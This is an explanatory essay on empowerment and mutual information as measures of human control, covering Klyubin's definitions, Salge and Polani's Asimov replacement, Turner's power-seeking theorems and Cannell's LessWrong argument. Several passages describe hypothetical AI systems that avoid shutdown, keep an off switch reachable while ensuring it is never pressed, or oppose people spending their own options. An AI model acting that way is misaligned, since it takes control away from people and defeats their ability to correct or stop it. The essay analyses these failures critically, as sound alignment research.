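# Empowerment and mutual information as measures of human control, and the danger of maximising them

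## Mutual information, channel capacity and empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can change what happens afterwards. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. An agent has zero bits of empowerment if all its actions lead to the same result, and one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two results. Each further bit doubles the number of results it can reliably bring about. The measure can be applied to a bacterium, a robot or a person, and it does not depend on what the agent wants, so researchers later proposed it as a measure of human control and as a quantity that an AI system could maximise for somebody whose wishes it does not know.

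The idea dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a utility function (a score for how good a situation is) that a designer would not have to rebuild for every new task. They noticed that quite different pursuits all lead to having more options. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and Othello players do well to seek positions with many available moves. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and they wanted a way to quantify it. *Empowerment*, their companion paper of the same year, points out that counting the available actions would not work, because two actions can have the same effect and one action can have different effects on different occasions.

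### From entropy to empowerment

The building blocks are Claude Shannon's. The entropy of a random quantity $S$,

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s),$$

is the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has none, and a quantity with $k$ equally likely values has $\log_2 k$ bits. The conditional entropy $H(S|A)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $A$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

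$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A).$$

Let $A$ be an agent's action and $S$ the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$ is large when the later state varies a lot and the action accounts for the variation. If the world changes at random whatever the agent does, $H(S)$ and $H(S|A)$ are large but equal, so $I(A;S)$ is zero. It is also zero if the world never changes.

Mutual information depends on how the world responds to each action, $p(s|a)$, and also on how often the agent takes each action, $p(a)$. Shannon's channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing:

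$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

For a telephone line, $A$ is the signal sent, $S$ the signal received, and $C$ the most information that can get through. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's body and surroundings as the line. The agent's $n$-step empowerment in a situation $s_0$ is the capacity from its next $n$ actions to the state that follows them:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s_0) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s_0).$$

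The number $n$ is the horizon, and it is a choice of whoever does the measuring.

### Why free choice matters

Mutual information is symmetric, so we learn as much about $S$ from $A$ as about $A$ from $S$. We therefore cannot use it to tell whether either influences the other, or in which direction. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that capacity assumes complete control over the input, which makes it asymmetric and causal. They pictured an agent with "free will", whose actions do not depend on the state of the world.

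Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella exactly on the days when it is going to rain, which is half of them. Umbrella and rain then share one bit of mutual information, though the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Maximising over $p(a)$ doesn't fix this if we estimate the channel from the commuter's diary. The diary shows rain on every umbrella day and on no other, as it would if umbrellas caused rain, so the capacity is still one bit. If the commuter instead decides by tossing a coin each morning, umbrella and rain become independent and the capacity is zero.

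*Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), defines the channel by intervention, following Judea Pearl's account of causation. The distribution $p(s|a)$ has to describe what happens when someone sets the action from outside. Observed data can be used instead only if one can rule out a common cause of action and outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action. A log of what people did and what followed is therefore not enough by itself to determine their empowerment.

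### A grid and a switch

The standard illustration is an agent on a square grid with five moves: one step in any of four directions, or staying put. Each move has one certain result, so $H(S|A)=0$ and the mutual information is $H(S)$. This is greatest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. In the open, the agent can reach five cells in one step, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only three cells, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. At the end of a blind alley it can reach two, which gives one bit.

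Klyubin and colleagues found that the open-grid value for $n$ steps is $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$, which gives 3.70 bits for two steps and 5.93 for five. They also mapped empowerment in a walled maze of ten cells by ten. At one step the values ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to the agent. At five steps they ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits and were highest in cells that were close to much of the maze. If the horizon is too long, the measure no longer distinguishes between cells. Salge and colleagues note that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same value ($\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits). They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

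Noise changes the arithmetic. Take a two-way switch that works 90% of the time: the lamp matches the switch in nine cases out of ten and does the opposite in the tenth. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the setting is

$$H(S|A) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

If both settings are equally common, the lamp is on half the time, $H(S)=1$, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. No other way of using the switch gives more, so the switch's capacity is 0.53 bits. A failure rate of one in ten removes almost half of the one bit a reliable switch would carry, because nobody looking at the lamp can tell which cases went wrong.

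### What counts as the outcome

In the 2005 definition, the channel ends in the agent's own sensor, so effects the agent cannot perceive do not count as control. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neuron in your brain that you can cause to fire. A neurosurgeon may see that you control it, but you will not know it if you never perceive the result.

They tested the difference on the grid by adding a box. When the agent can push the box and its sensor detects the box's position, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can still push the box but its sensor doesn't detect the box's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. If the box can't be moved, empowerment is the same whether or not the sensor detects its position.

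*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) distinguishes observation empowerment, where the channel ends in the sensor, from state empowerment, where it ends in the state of the world. If the sensor reads only the state, observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment, because the reading cannot carry more information about the actions than the state does. Most proposals for measuring human control use the state. The channel can also end in selected features of the state. For example, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes the sensor as a matrix that picks out the components of the state the agent seeks to control.

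The choice of which observations to count can determine the result. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, wanted to show empowerment rising as a simulated agent learns about a T-shaped maze. In the maze that came with their software, each observation combined the agent's position, its reward and a cue, giving 24 possible combinations. Every action produced a different set of observations, so empowerment was already at its maximum before the agent had learned anything. They had to build a smaller maze, with four possible observations, to see the effect.

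The smaller maze also shows that empowerment depends on what the agent knows. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, assigned at random, and an agent that enters an arm stays there. A third action is to look at a cue that reveals which arm is which. At the start, left and right each have an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. The cue is the other, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. After looking at the cue, it has three distinguishable options and 1.58 bits. Inside an arm, its empowerment is zero. Wilson and colleagues compute these values from the agent's beliefs about its world, which they call subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities, and the two agree to the extent that the beliefs are accurate.

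### Plans fixed in advance and plans that adapt

In the definition above, the agent chooses all $n$ actions beforehand and carries them out without observing anything along the way. This is called open-loop empowerment, and Salge and colleagues report that most work up to 2013 used only this form, because it allows a whole sequence to be treated as a single action. People, however, adjust their actions to what they observe. Closed-loop empowerment accounts for this by letting each action depend on what has happened so far.

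The two have different values in the small T-maze. An agent that must fix two moves in advance can either end up in an arm, with even odds of cheese or shock, or stay at the cue, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent can look before it moves, it can choose between getting the cheese, getting the shock and staying, which raises its empowerment to 1.58 bits. In a fully predictable world, the two values are equal because the agent learns nothing new by observing.

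Feedback causes a difficulty for ordinary mutual information, because once actions respond to states, information also flows from the world into the actions. Someone who writes down each day's weather produces a notebook with a great deal of information about the weather and no influence on it. The remedy is James Massey's directed information,

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

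At each step, it counts only the information about the new state that the actions so far add to what the earlier states already provide. Every term is zero for the weather diarist.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define empowerment as the largest directed information that any reactive way of behaving can achieve, and count the whole path of states instead of only the last one. This is the most generous version. It can never be smaller than the 2005 version with the state as target, because it allows fixed plans and the path includes the final state. Over $T$ steps it is at most $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions available at each step. On the open grid, two steps give 3.70 bits if only the final cell counts and 4.64 bits if the route counts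 too. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same outcome, horizon and treatment of feedback.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment measures an agent's potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it. The distribution over actions that attains the maximum is used to score the situation, and the agent never has to follow it. Wilson and colleagues borrow Polani's example of a footballer who could send the ball almost anywhere but, in front of an open goal, has only one option if they want to score.

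*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the maximisation and measures the information that a person's actual behaviour carries into the future. Its name for the result is effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A_t;\,S^{+}\mid S_t)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $S^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the measure reaches. The reason for the change is largely practical. A system that works alongside someone has samples of what that person does, but not of what they might do if they behaved in a way that gave them more influence.

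The change has a consequence that follows in one line from the symmetry of mutual information:

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A|S) \le H(A).$$

Effective empowerment at any moment cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's actions or the empowerment of the same channel, which is the maximum effective empowerment over all behaviours. If somebody leaves the unreliable switch up nine days in ten, the entropy of their actions is 0.47 bits and 0.21 bits of information reach the lamp, well under the capacity of 0.53 bits. If they always leave it up, effective empowerment is zero, although the capacity is still 0.53 bits.

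An agent that knows what it wants and always takes the best action is in that position. Wilson and colleagues observe that a cheese-loving agent in their maze would have zero empowerment throughout, on a measure that takes its preferences into account. But the result depends on what the observer knows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who pursues one of $N$ possible goals by a fixed rule for each. An observer who knows the goal can predict the actions, so they generate no directed information. To an observer who doesn't know the goal, the person's behaviour is a mixture of the different rules and can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 2 bits for four equally likely goals. A low value may therefore mean that the world does not respond to the person, or only that the person had no reason to vary their actions.

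### Computing the numbers

For a small world with finite lists of actions and outcomes, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity to any precision one likes. It starts with equal probability on every action. For each action $a$ it then computes how far the results of $a$ stand apart from the average result:

$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s|a')}.$$

The algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats. This shifts probability from redundant actions to those with distinctive results. In every round, the average of $d(a)$ over the current probabilities is the mutual information they achieve, so it is a lower bound on capacity, and the largest single $d(a)$ is an upper bound.

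In the corner of the grid, the algorithm converges in one round. With equal weight on five moves, the agent stays put three times in five. The average of $d(a)$, which is the lower bound, is 1.37 bits, and the largest value, which is the upper bound, is 2.32 bits. After one update, each of the three possible cells has probability one third, and both bounds equal 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm on 50,000 randomly generated situations until the bounds differed by no more than a hundred-millionth of a nat (a nat is 1.44 bits).

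(*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the mutual information as equal to the largest of these distances. That is true of the distribution that attains capacity. Under ordinary behaviour the mutual information is the average distance, which is usually smaller.)

Empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons because there are so many possible action sequences. With five moves available at each step, ten steps give nearly ten million. One way to reduce the number is impoverished empowerment, described by Salge and colleagues, which keeps only the short sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from where they end. Leaving out sequences can't raise the capacity, so for a given horizon this estimate errs on the low side.

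In continuous worlds, a noiseless reading could in principle carry unlimited information. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask for a stated level of noise or a finite resolution, which anyone comparing two systems must hold fixed. Even then, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), no algorithm computes the capacity for continuous variables in general. A common approximation treats the world near the current state as linear with Gaussian noise. A procedure called water-filling then divides the agent's limited signal power among the independent directions in which its actions can move the state, giving most of it to the least noisy. The result is exact for the linear model but can be too high or too low for the real world, depending on what the model gets wrong.

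For larger systems researchers turn to learned estimates. A variational estimate trains a decoder $q(a|s)$ to guess the action from its outcome and uses the inequality

$$I(A;S) \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a|s)\big].$$

The two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities are correct. For the unreliable switch, with both settings equally common, a decoder that assigns 90% probability to the setting that matches the lamp gives the full 0.53 bits. An overconfident decoder that assigns it 99% gives only 0.32 bits. If the search for the best $p(a)$ also stops early, the estimate of empowerment falls further below the true value.

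*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses contrastive estimates, which come from training a model to pick the outcome that followed an action from a set that also contains outcomes of other actions. In the usual form, with $K$ candidates, the training score gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and this bound can never exceed $\log_2 K$, however much influence there is. The guarantee applies to the average score, but the model's output for a single action and outcome can be too high or too low.

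All these lower bounds hold for averages over the true distribution. An estimate can be too high if it uses few samples or scores the decoder on its own training data, and using a learned simulator instead of the real world can make it too high or too low. Comparing lower bounds also doesn't establish which of two situations offers more empowerment. If the estimator underestimates empowerment by 0.1 bits in one situation and 1 bit in the other, it can rank them in the wrong order, and an assistant relying on the estimates could then choose the situation with less empowerment.

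## The case for using empowerment as a stand-in for human control

Suppose the residents of a care home can ask the kitchen for any of four dinners. If the kitchen always sends what a resident asked for, the resident has 2 bits of empowerment over dinner. If the kitchen ignores the orders, that empowerment is zero. We can calculate both values without knowing what any resident likes to eat.

Empowerment is attractive as a measure of human control mostly because an assistant can estimate it without knowing what a person wants. Helping someone usually requires finding out what they want, which the assistant may get wrong. Estimating their empowerment requires only a model of what they can do and what would follow. The results also agree with common sense in many simple cases. Someone who is dead, or tied up so tightly that no movement or cry has any effect, has zero empowerment. Tools raise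 empowerment if they make new outcomes possible, and repairs raise it by making outcomes more reliable. Empowerment also depends on a person's body, so a lift adds far more to the empowerment of a wheelchair user than to that of someone who can climb the stairs.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that a designer doesn't have to add a separate penalty for death, because death already reduces empowerment to zero. They also cite evidence that people mind losing control. Martin Seligman argued in 1975 that people's mental health suffers when their actions have no effect or only random effects. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith reported in 2013 that people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high.

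### Do people seek empowerment?

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for signs of this in Little Alchemy 2, an online game that offers no external reward for playing. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game's developer supplied records of 29,493 people who tried 4.7 million combinations over three weeks in 2019.

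In the study, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can produce when combined with others. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" one. This is a count, not a channel capacity, but the result of each combination is certain, so capacity would rank the elements in the same order.

Players don't know the recipes, so Brändle and colleagues had to model what players might guess. They trained two neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on parts of the recipe list. One network predicted whether a pair would combine, and the other predicted what it would make. Together, these predictions gave each pair an expected empowerment. The researchers then compared each pair a player tried with a random pair that the same player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choices with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used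 elements. People were also more likely to keep playing if they had just found empowering elements, but recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a smaller version of the game, and 98 others played a version with the same recipes but with scrambled pictures and made-up names, which removed the elements' meanings. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with meanings and −0.05 without them. So players seem to have used what they knew about the world to predict which elements would be useful.

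It is less clear how much of this reflects a taste for options. Part of the effect comes from guessing which pairs will work. When Brändle and colleagues compared each choice only with alternatives that would equally have succeeded or failed, the coefficient (now based on the true recipes) was 0.08. With millions of trials, even an effect of that size is statistically significant. Brändle and colleagues also acknowledge that players might have been pursuing their own goals, such as making a particular element. Someone who wants a large collection has a good reason to make elements that lead to many others, and participants in the follow-up experiment earned ten cents for each new element.

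Players of the game also never have to give anything up. An element they have made stays in their inventory for good, so using their options never reduces them. The study is good evidence that people pursue options when they don't have to sacrifice anything for them. It doesn't show what people would sacrifice for more options, or whether they would want somebody else to maximise their options for them.

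### Why options help with most goals

The theoretical argument for empowerment starts, as Klyubin and colleagues did, from the fact that money and similar resources are useful for many different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. If that is right, an assistant that doesn't know someone's goal can still help by putting them in a position to reach most goals. The argument doesn't require people to want options for their own sake.

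*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved versions of this claim for Markov decision processes. These are models with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities and each state carries a reward. The agent always knows its current state and acts optimally.

Suppose an agent at a fork in a corridor can go left to one room or right to three, and has to stay for good in whichever room it enters. It cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four rooms, and 18 of them put the largest reward on the right, so going right is optimal for most of them.

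This is also what "most" means in the theorems. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states favour the tendency as oppose it. Turner and colleagues show that when an agent chooses between two actions, the one that keeps more options open tends to be optimal in this sense, however heavily the agent discounts the future, if two conditions hold. The futures that this action allows must contain a copy of the futures that the other allows, with some states swapped. The agent must also be able to reach either set of futures only through one of the two actions.

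These conditions are hard to satisfy. If the agent cares only about average reward, as in the corridor, it is enough to compare sets of places or cycles in which it could settle, provided that the sets don't overlap with each other's alternatives. Optimal agents then tend to end up in the larger set. Designers often represent shutting down an AI system as a single state with no way out, so an optimal agent will avoid shutdown for most reward functions if it could settle in several other states. Similarly, dying in Pac-Man leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities.

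The theorems don't cover agents that act less than optimally or see only part of their world, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. Irregular randomness can also break the symmetry the proofs need. Counting all rearrangements equally doesn't predict which reward function a designer will choose, since designers try to pick good ones.

### POWER and empowerment

To say when an agent has more control, Turner and colleagues defined a quantity they call POWER:

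$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, because the agent is already there, and rescales the rest to an average per step. POWER therefore measures how well an optimal agent does on average over a range of possible goals.

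Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can go to any of $k$ places and stay there has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$, the expected largest of $k$ draws, and an empowerment of $\log_2 k$. Going from a thousand options to a million doubles empowerment, from about 10 to about 20 bits, but raises POWER by less than 0.001, because the best of a thousand options is already likely to be close to the maximum of 1.

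The two measures can also rank situations differently. Suppose one machine reliably delivers either of two lasting outcomes. A second machine offers four, delivers the chosen one 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four at random. The reliable machine gives 1 bit of empowerment and the second gives 0.87 bits. With the same uniform rewards as before, the reliable machine has a POWER of 0.67 and the second has 0.71. An assistant that maximised empowerment would provide the reliable machine, although the person would do better with the second on average over these goals.

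Unlike empowerment, POWER requires somebody to choose the distribution of goals. If the distribution puts all the reward on being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this problem by proving that states with more options have more POWER for most rearrangements of any distribution.

Seeking POWER isn't always the best plan. In a counterexample from Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so one action can lead to higher POWER even though the other is the better choice for most goals.

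The theorems support the idea that options help with most goals. But they are not about channel capacity, so anyone who cites them in favour of maximising empowerment must also show that the theorems' measure agrees with channel capacity in the situations that matter.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that. And it must protect its own existence as long as this conflicts with neither of the other duties. Salge and Polani wanted something with a similar purpose that doesn't require a robot to understand words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They proposed that a robot should keep three channel capacities high:

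| Quantity | Channel | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | From the person's actions to what the person senses | Protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to what the robot senses | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to what the robot senses | Protect itself |

Salge and Polani simulated a room in which a laser beam stops a person from passing but doesn't hurt the robot. They computed the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. It was highest when the robot blocked the beam so that the person could pass, and low when the robot stood close enough to get in the person's way. They didn't have to program a rule about lasers or keeping one's distance.

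The substitute for obedience, transfer empowerment, is looser. It is high when the person's actions have a predictable effect on the robot, for instance because the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. The robot only has to respond consistently, so one that always turned left when told to turn right would score as well as an obedient one. Salge and Polani accept that this doesn't reproduce Asimov's law, and suggest that people could learn a consistent robot's responses and use their own movements as commands.

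They also considered the opposite channel, from the robot's actions to what the person senses. Maximising this channel would also keep the robot close to the person, but it would give the robot a reason to take control away from them. In their simulation, the robot lost control over its own position exactly where the person gained it. Control over a shared thing is limited, so it matters whose control a robot is increasing.

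Combining the three quantities is difficult. Asimov ranked his laws, but a robot that ranked human empowerment first would never get to the other two quantities, because there is nearly always some small way to increase human empowerment further. A weighted sum avoids this problem but leaves open what the weights should be. In a computer game that Salge and Polani describe, a companion character using such a sum escaped its own death first, which led to minor damage to the player, and only then dealt with the player's attackers. Salge and Polani think this may well have been in the player's interest, since a living companion is useful later.

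Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would need only human empowerment as its goal, since it would keep itself working and respond to people so that it could be useful to them later. This is instrumental convergence again, and it also gives the robot a reason to avoid being shut down. They note that an agent maximising its own empowerment might like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but would not jump. A robot that valued a person's options in the same way might keep its off switch within their reach and still try to make sure that they never pressed it.

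Salge and Polani meant the three quantities to guide a robot alongside its main task, and did not claim to have a complete account of ethical behaviour. They use examples that look only a few steps ahead, and mention that environmental law would need a much longer horizon because it restricts what people can do now to prevent damage later.

### Cannell's argument for empowering everyone

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes much further. It argues that a safe AI more capable than humans would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could simply empower people. The argument begins with the premise that at least one of these statements is true:

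- Instrumental convergence to empowerment doesn't hold in realistic environments.
- Seeking approximate empowerment isn't useful for an artificial general intelligence.
- Such an AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between an altruistic and a selfish AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three statements. He considers convergence obvious and well supported, thinks its truth mostly settles whether it is useful, and finds it hard to believe that a powerful AI could work without models of itself and others. That leaves the fourth, and he infers that altruistic AI may be easier to build than many people expect, since almost all the work for one kind would serve for the other.

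One commenter objected that all four statements could be false, and that the essay gives no reason to think otherwise. The objection seems right. An AI might, for example, care about something other than anybody's empowerment, and seek power only to achieve it. Even if the fourth statement is true and little separates the two designs, people might not like what the altruistic one did.

For that, Cannell relies on a claim about plans. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ what a person really values, $P$ their empowerment, and $f$ a procedure that finds the best plan for a given score. In the comments he writes the claim roughly like this:

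$$\lim_{\beta\to1} f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

Someone who cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present has a discount factor $\beta$ close to 1. Cannell claims that for such a person the best plans for nearly all reasonable values merge into a "convergent golden path", and that an empowerment maximiser would take this same path. If so, the AI could leave $V$ out and use $P$.

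He attributes this to convergence theorems, but the results of Turner and colleagues don't show it. In the forked corridor, most rewards favour going right, but which of the three rooms the agent should then enter depends entirely on the rewards. Agents with different rewards follow similar plans while they gather resources and keep their options open, but their plans diverge when they use those resources.

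Letting the discount factor $\beta$ approach 1 makes this worse. Suppose someone gathers resources for 100 steps and uses them from then on. The gathering phase carries 63% of the total weight when $\beta$ is 0.99, but only 1% when $\beta$ is 0.9999. So the more someone cares about the long run, the less weight they give to the gathering phase, which is the part of the plan that everyone shares.

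A small example shows how the formula can fail. A woman with savings can keep them or spend everything on a garden, a school or a telescope, and she can't undo a purchase. While she keeps the money, she has four possible outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. After any purchase, only one outcome remains and her empowerment is zero. If she cares only about having the garden, she should save until she can afford it and then buy it. The plan that maximises her empowerment also has her save, but she never buys anything. The same is true if she wants the school or the telescope, whatever the discount factor.

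Cannell agrees that empowerment always favours keeping options over using them, and that it approximates only the long-term part of what people want. This is why the title says "almost", and he suggests using learned human values for the short term. He also concedes that his formula fails for someone who wants to die. But the garden was the purpose of the woman's long-term plan, not a short-term pleasure that distracts her from it.

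He also defends empowerment on the grounds that human values are uncertain and change over time. An AI that handled this properly would hedge as widely as possible over what people might come to want, and he says that maximising empowerment is equivalent to this hedging for a wide class of values. The two machines above are evidence against a general equivalence, because the uniform distribution of rewards used there favours the machine with less empowerment. Turner and colleagues call that distribution the maximum-entropy one, meaning the most noncommittal.

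### The dispute over final values

Cannell wrote that the values that depart most from empowerment are also the least robust, and the most likely to change as people and their culture change. He thought building them into an AI would be a mistake. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that these are the values that decide what the future will be like. What somebody finally does with the resources determines whether the future consists of paperclips, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, or a varied society of people. People may accept that their values will change, but they care how, and would not be content to have them deleted or replaced at random.

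Byrnes also questioned Cannell's description of curiosity, status and fun as serving empowerment. He argued that evolution may have given people these drives because they tend to lead to empowerment, but that people now want fun for its own sake. An AI that pursued only their empowerment would therefore be pursuing something different from what they want.

Cannell largely accepted the point about evolution but drew the opposite conclusion. Evolution optimised for a simple goal, reproductive success, and produced all the complexity of human values in the process. People who are no longer biological will still compete and need empowerment, so he expects a "vast and varied" society that continues today's cultural evolution. He says nearly all the values that really conflict with empowerment concern sex.

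This prediction about what competition will produce may be correct, but it doesn't show that people would choose the result. Evolution once produced creatures who value friendship and music, but that is weak evidence that optimising for something else would preserve those values. One reason to want an aligned AI is that it might protect such values from competitive pressure. Cannell acknowledges that a maximiser might want to change future people "in ways we would dislike". A problem would also be hard to notice early, since by his account altruistic and selfish AIs would behave alike at first.

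His better answer is that the AI doesn't have to care about gardens, because the woman does. He argues that an AI that truly sought her empowerment would also give her power over itself, which she could then use for whatever she valued. This is what makes the proposal attractive. But her channel capacity is the same whether or not she intends to use it, and she loses some of it whenever she makes a choice she can't take back. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, concluded that such an AI would oppose her doing the things she wanted power for, because doing them might use up her power.

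## What the mathematics shows the measures leave out

The woman with savings loses empowerment when she spends them on what she wants. Empowerment can also rank situations wrongly when nobody is spending anything, even if no AI system is maximising it. These errors follow from the definition, so a better estimate doesn't remove them. Channel capacity depends only on the possible actions, the possible outcomes and the probabilities that connect them, so it leaves out what the outcomes mean to the person, whether they matter, how large they are, and whether the person could find the right action.

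### Meaning

Suppose we swap the outcomes of an agent's actions around, so that each old outcome $s$ becomes a different new one, $f(s)$. The probabilities stay the same and only the names attached to them change. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so $H(f(S))=H(S)$ and $H(f(S)|A)=H(S|A)$, and therefore

$$I(A;f(S)) = I(A;S).$$

This is true for every way of choosing actions, so the capacity is the same too.

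*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes an interface that learns to turn a person's signals, such as hand gestures, into actions by maximising mutual information. The paper gives the example of a keyboard with shuffled keys. Each key still types exactly one character, so as much information passes from keys to text as before, but the keyboard is much harder to use.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same problem in an online discussion of that interface. He imagined being prompted on his screen to choose whether the light switch should be on (1) or off (0). He enters 1, and the AI responds by placing a coin heads up. His one bit of input has affected the world, but the score doesn't require that effect to involve the light.

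The reply was that Wentworth had been given an incomplete description of the objective. If $X_t$ is the user's command, $S_t$ the state in which they give it and $S_{t+1}$ the state that follows, the full objective is

$$I(S_t;X_t) + I(X_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t) = I(X_t;(S_t,S_{t+1})).$$

The coin scores well on the second term, which measures the information that passes from the command to the world. The first term measures how far the user's commands depend on the state they see. Reddy and colleagues include it because they assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, either from confusion or from trying one command after another to see what works. A shuffled keyboard should therefore score worse on the first term.

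But the algebra limits how much this helps. The two terms expand to

$$\big(H(X_t)-H(X_t|S_t)\big)+\big(H(X_t|S_t)-H(X_t|S_t,S_{t+1})\big).$$

The noise in the user's commands, $H(X_t|S_t)$, appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. If the outcome always reveals the command, as it does with the shuffled keyboard and the coin, then $H(X_t|S_t,S_{t+1})$ is zero and the objective equals $H(X_t)$, however confused the user is.

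Suppose the room is dark half the time and the user wants the light on only when it is dark. With a working lamp, the user answers 1 in the dark and 0 otherwise, and the objective is 1 bit. If the AI instead uses the answers to turn a coin, and the confused user starts answering at random, the answers no longer depend on whether the room is dark. The objective is still 1 bit because the coin follows the answers.

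The extra term does help if the lamp and the coin each obey only nine times in ten. The working lamp still scores 1 bit, because the darkness alone reveals the answer, while the coin with a confused user scores 0.53 bits. If the user hasn't noticed the problem and keeps answering sensibly, the coin also scores 1 bit. So the reply to Wentworth works only if bad interfaces make people erratic and the outcome leaves some doubt about what they commanded.

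### Relevance

Suppose one room has a working heating switch, which gives its occupant 1 bit of empowerment. In the room next door the heating is stuck, but a pad with eight keys turns a lamp eight different colours, which gives 3 bits. Somebody who cares about the temperature and not about the lamp would want the first room, but empowerment is higher in the second. Doubling the number of keys and colours to sixteen would add 1 bit, the same as repairing the heating.

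If only the temperature counts as the outcome, the switch scores 1 bit and the pad scores zero. Somebody then has to decide that temperature matters and colour doesn't, and much of the appeal of empowerment was that an assistant wouldn't need to know this.

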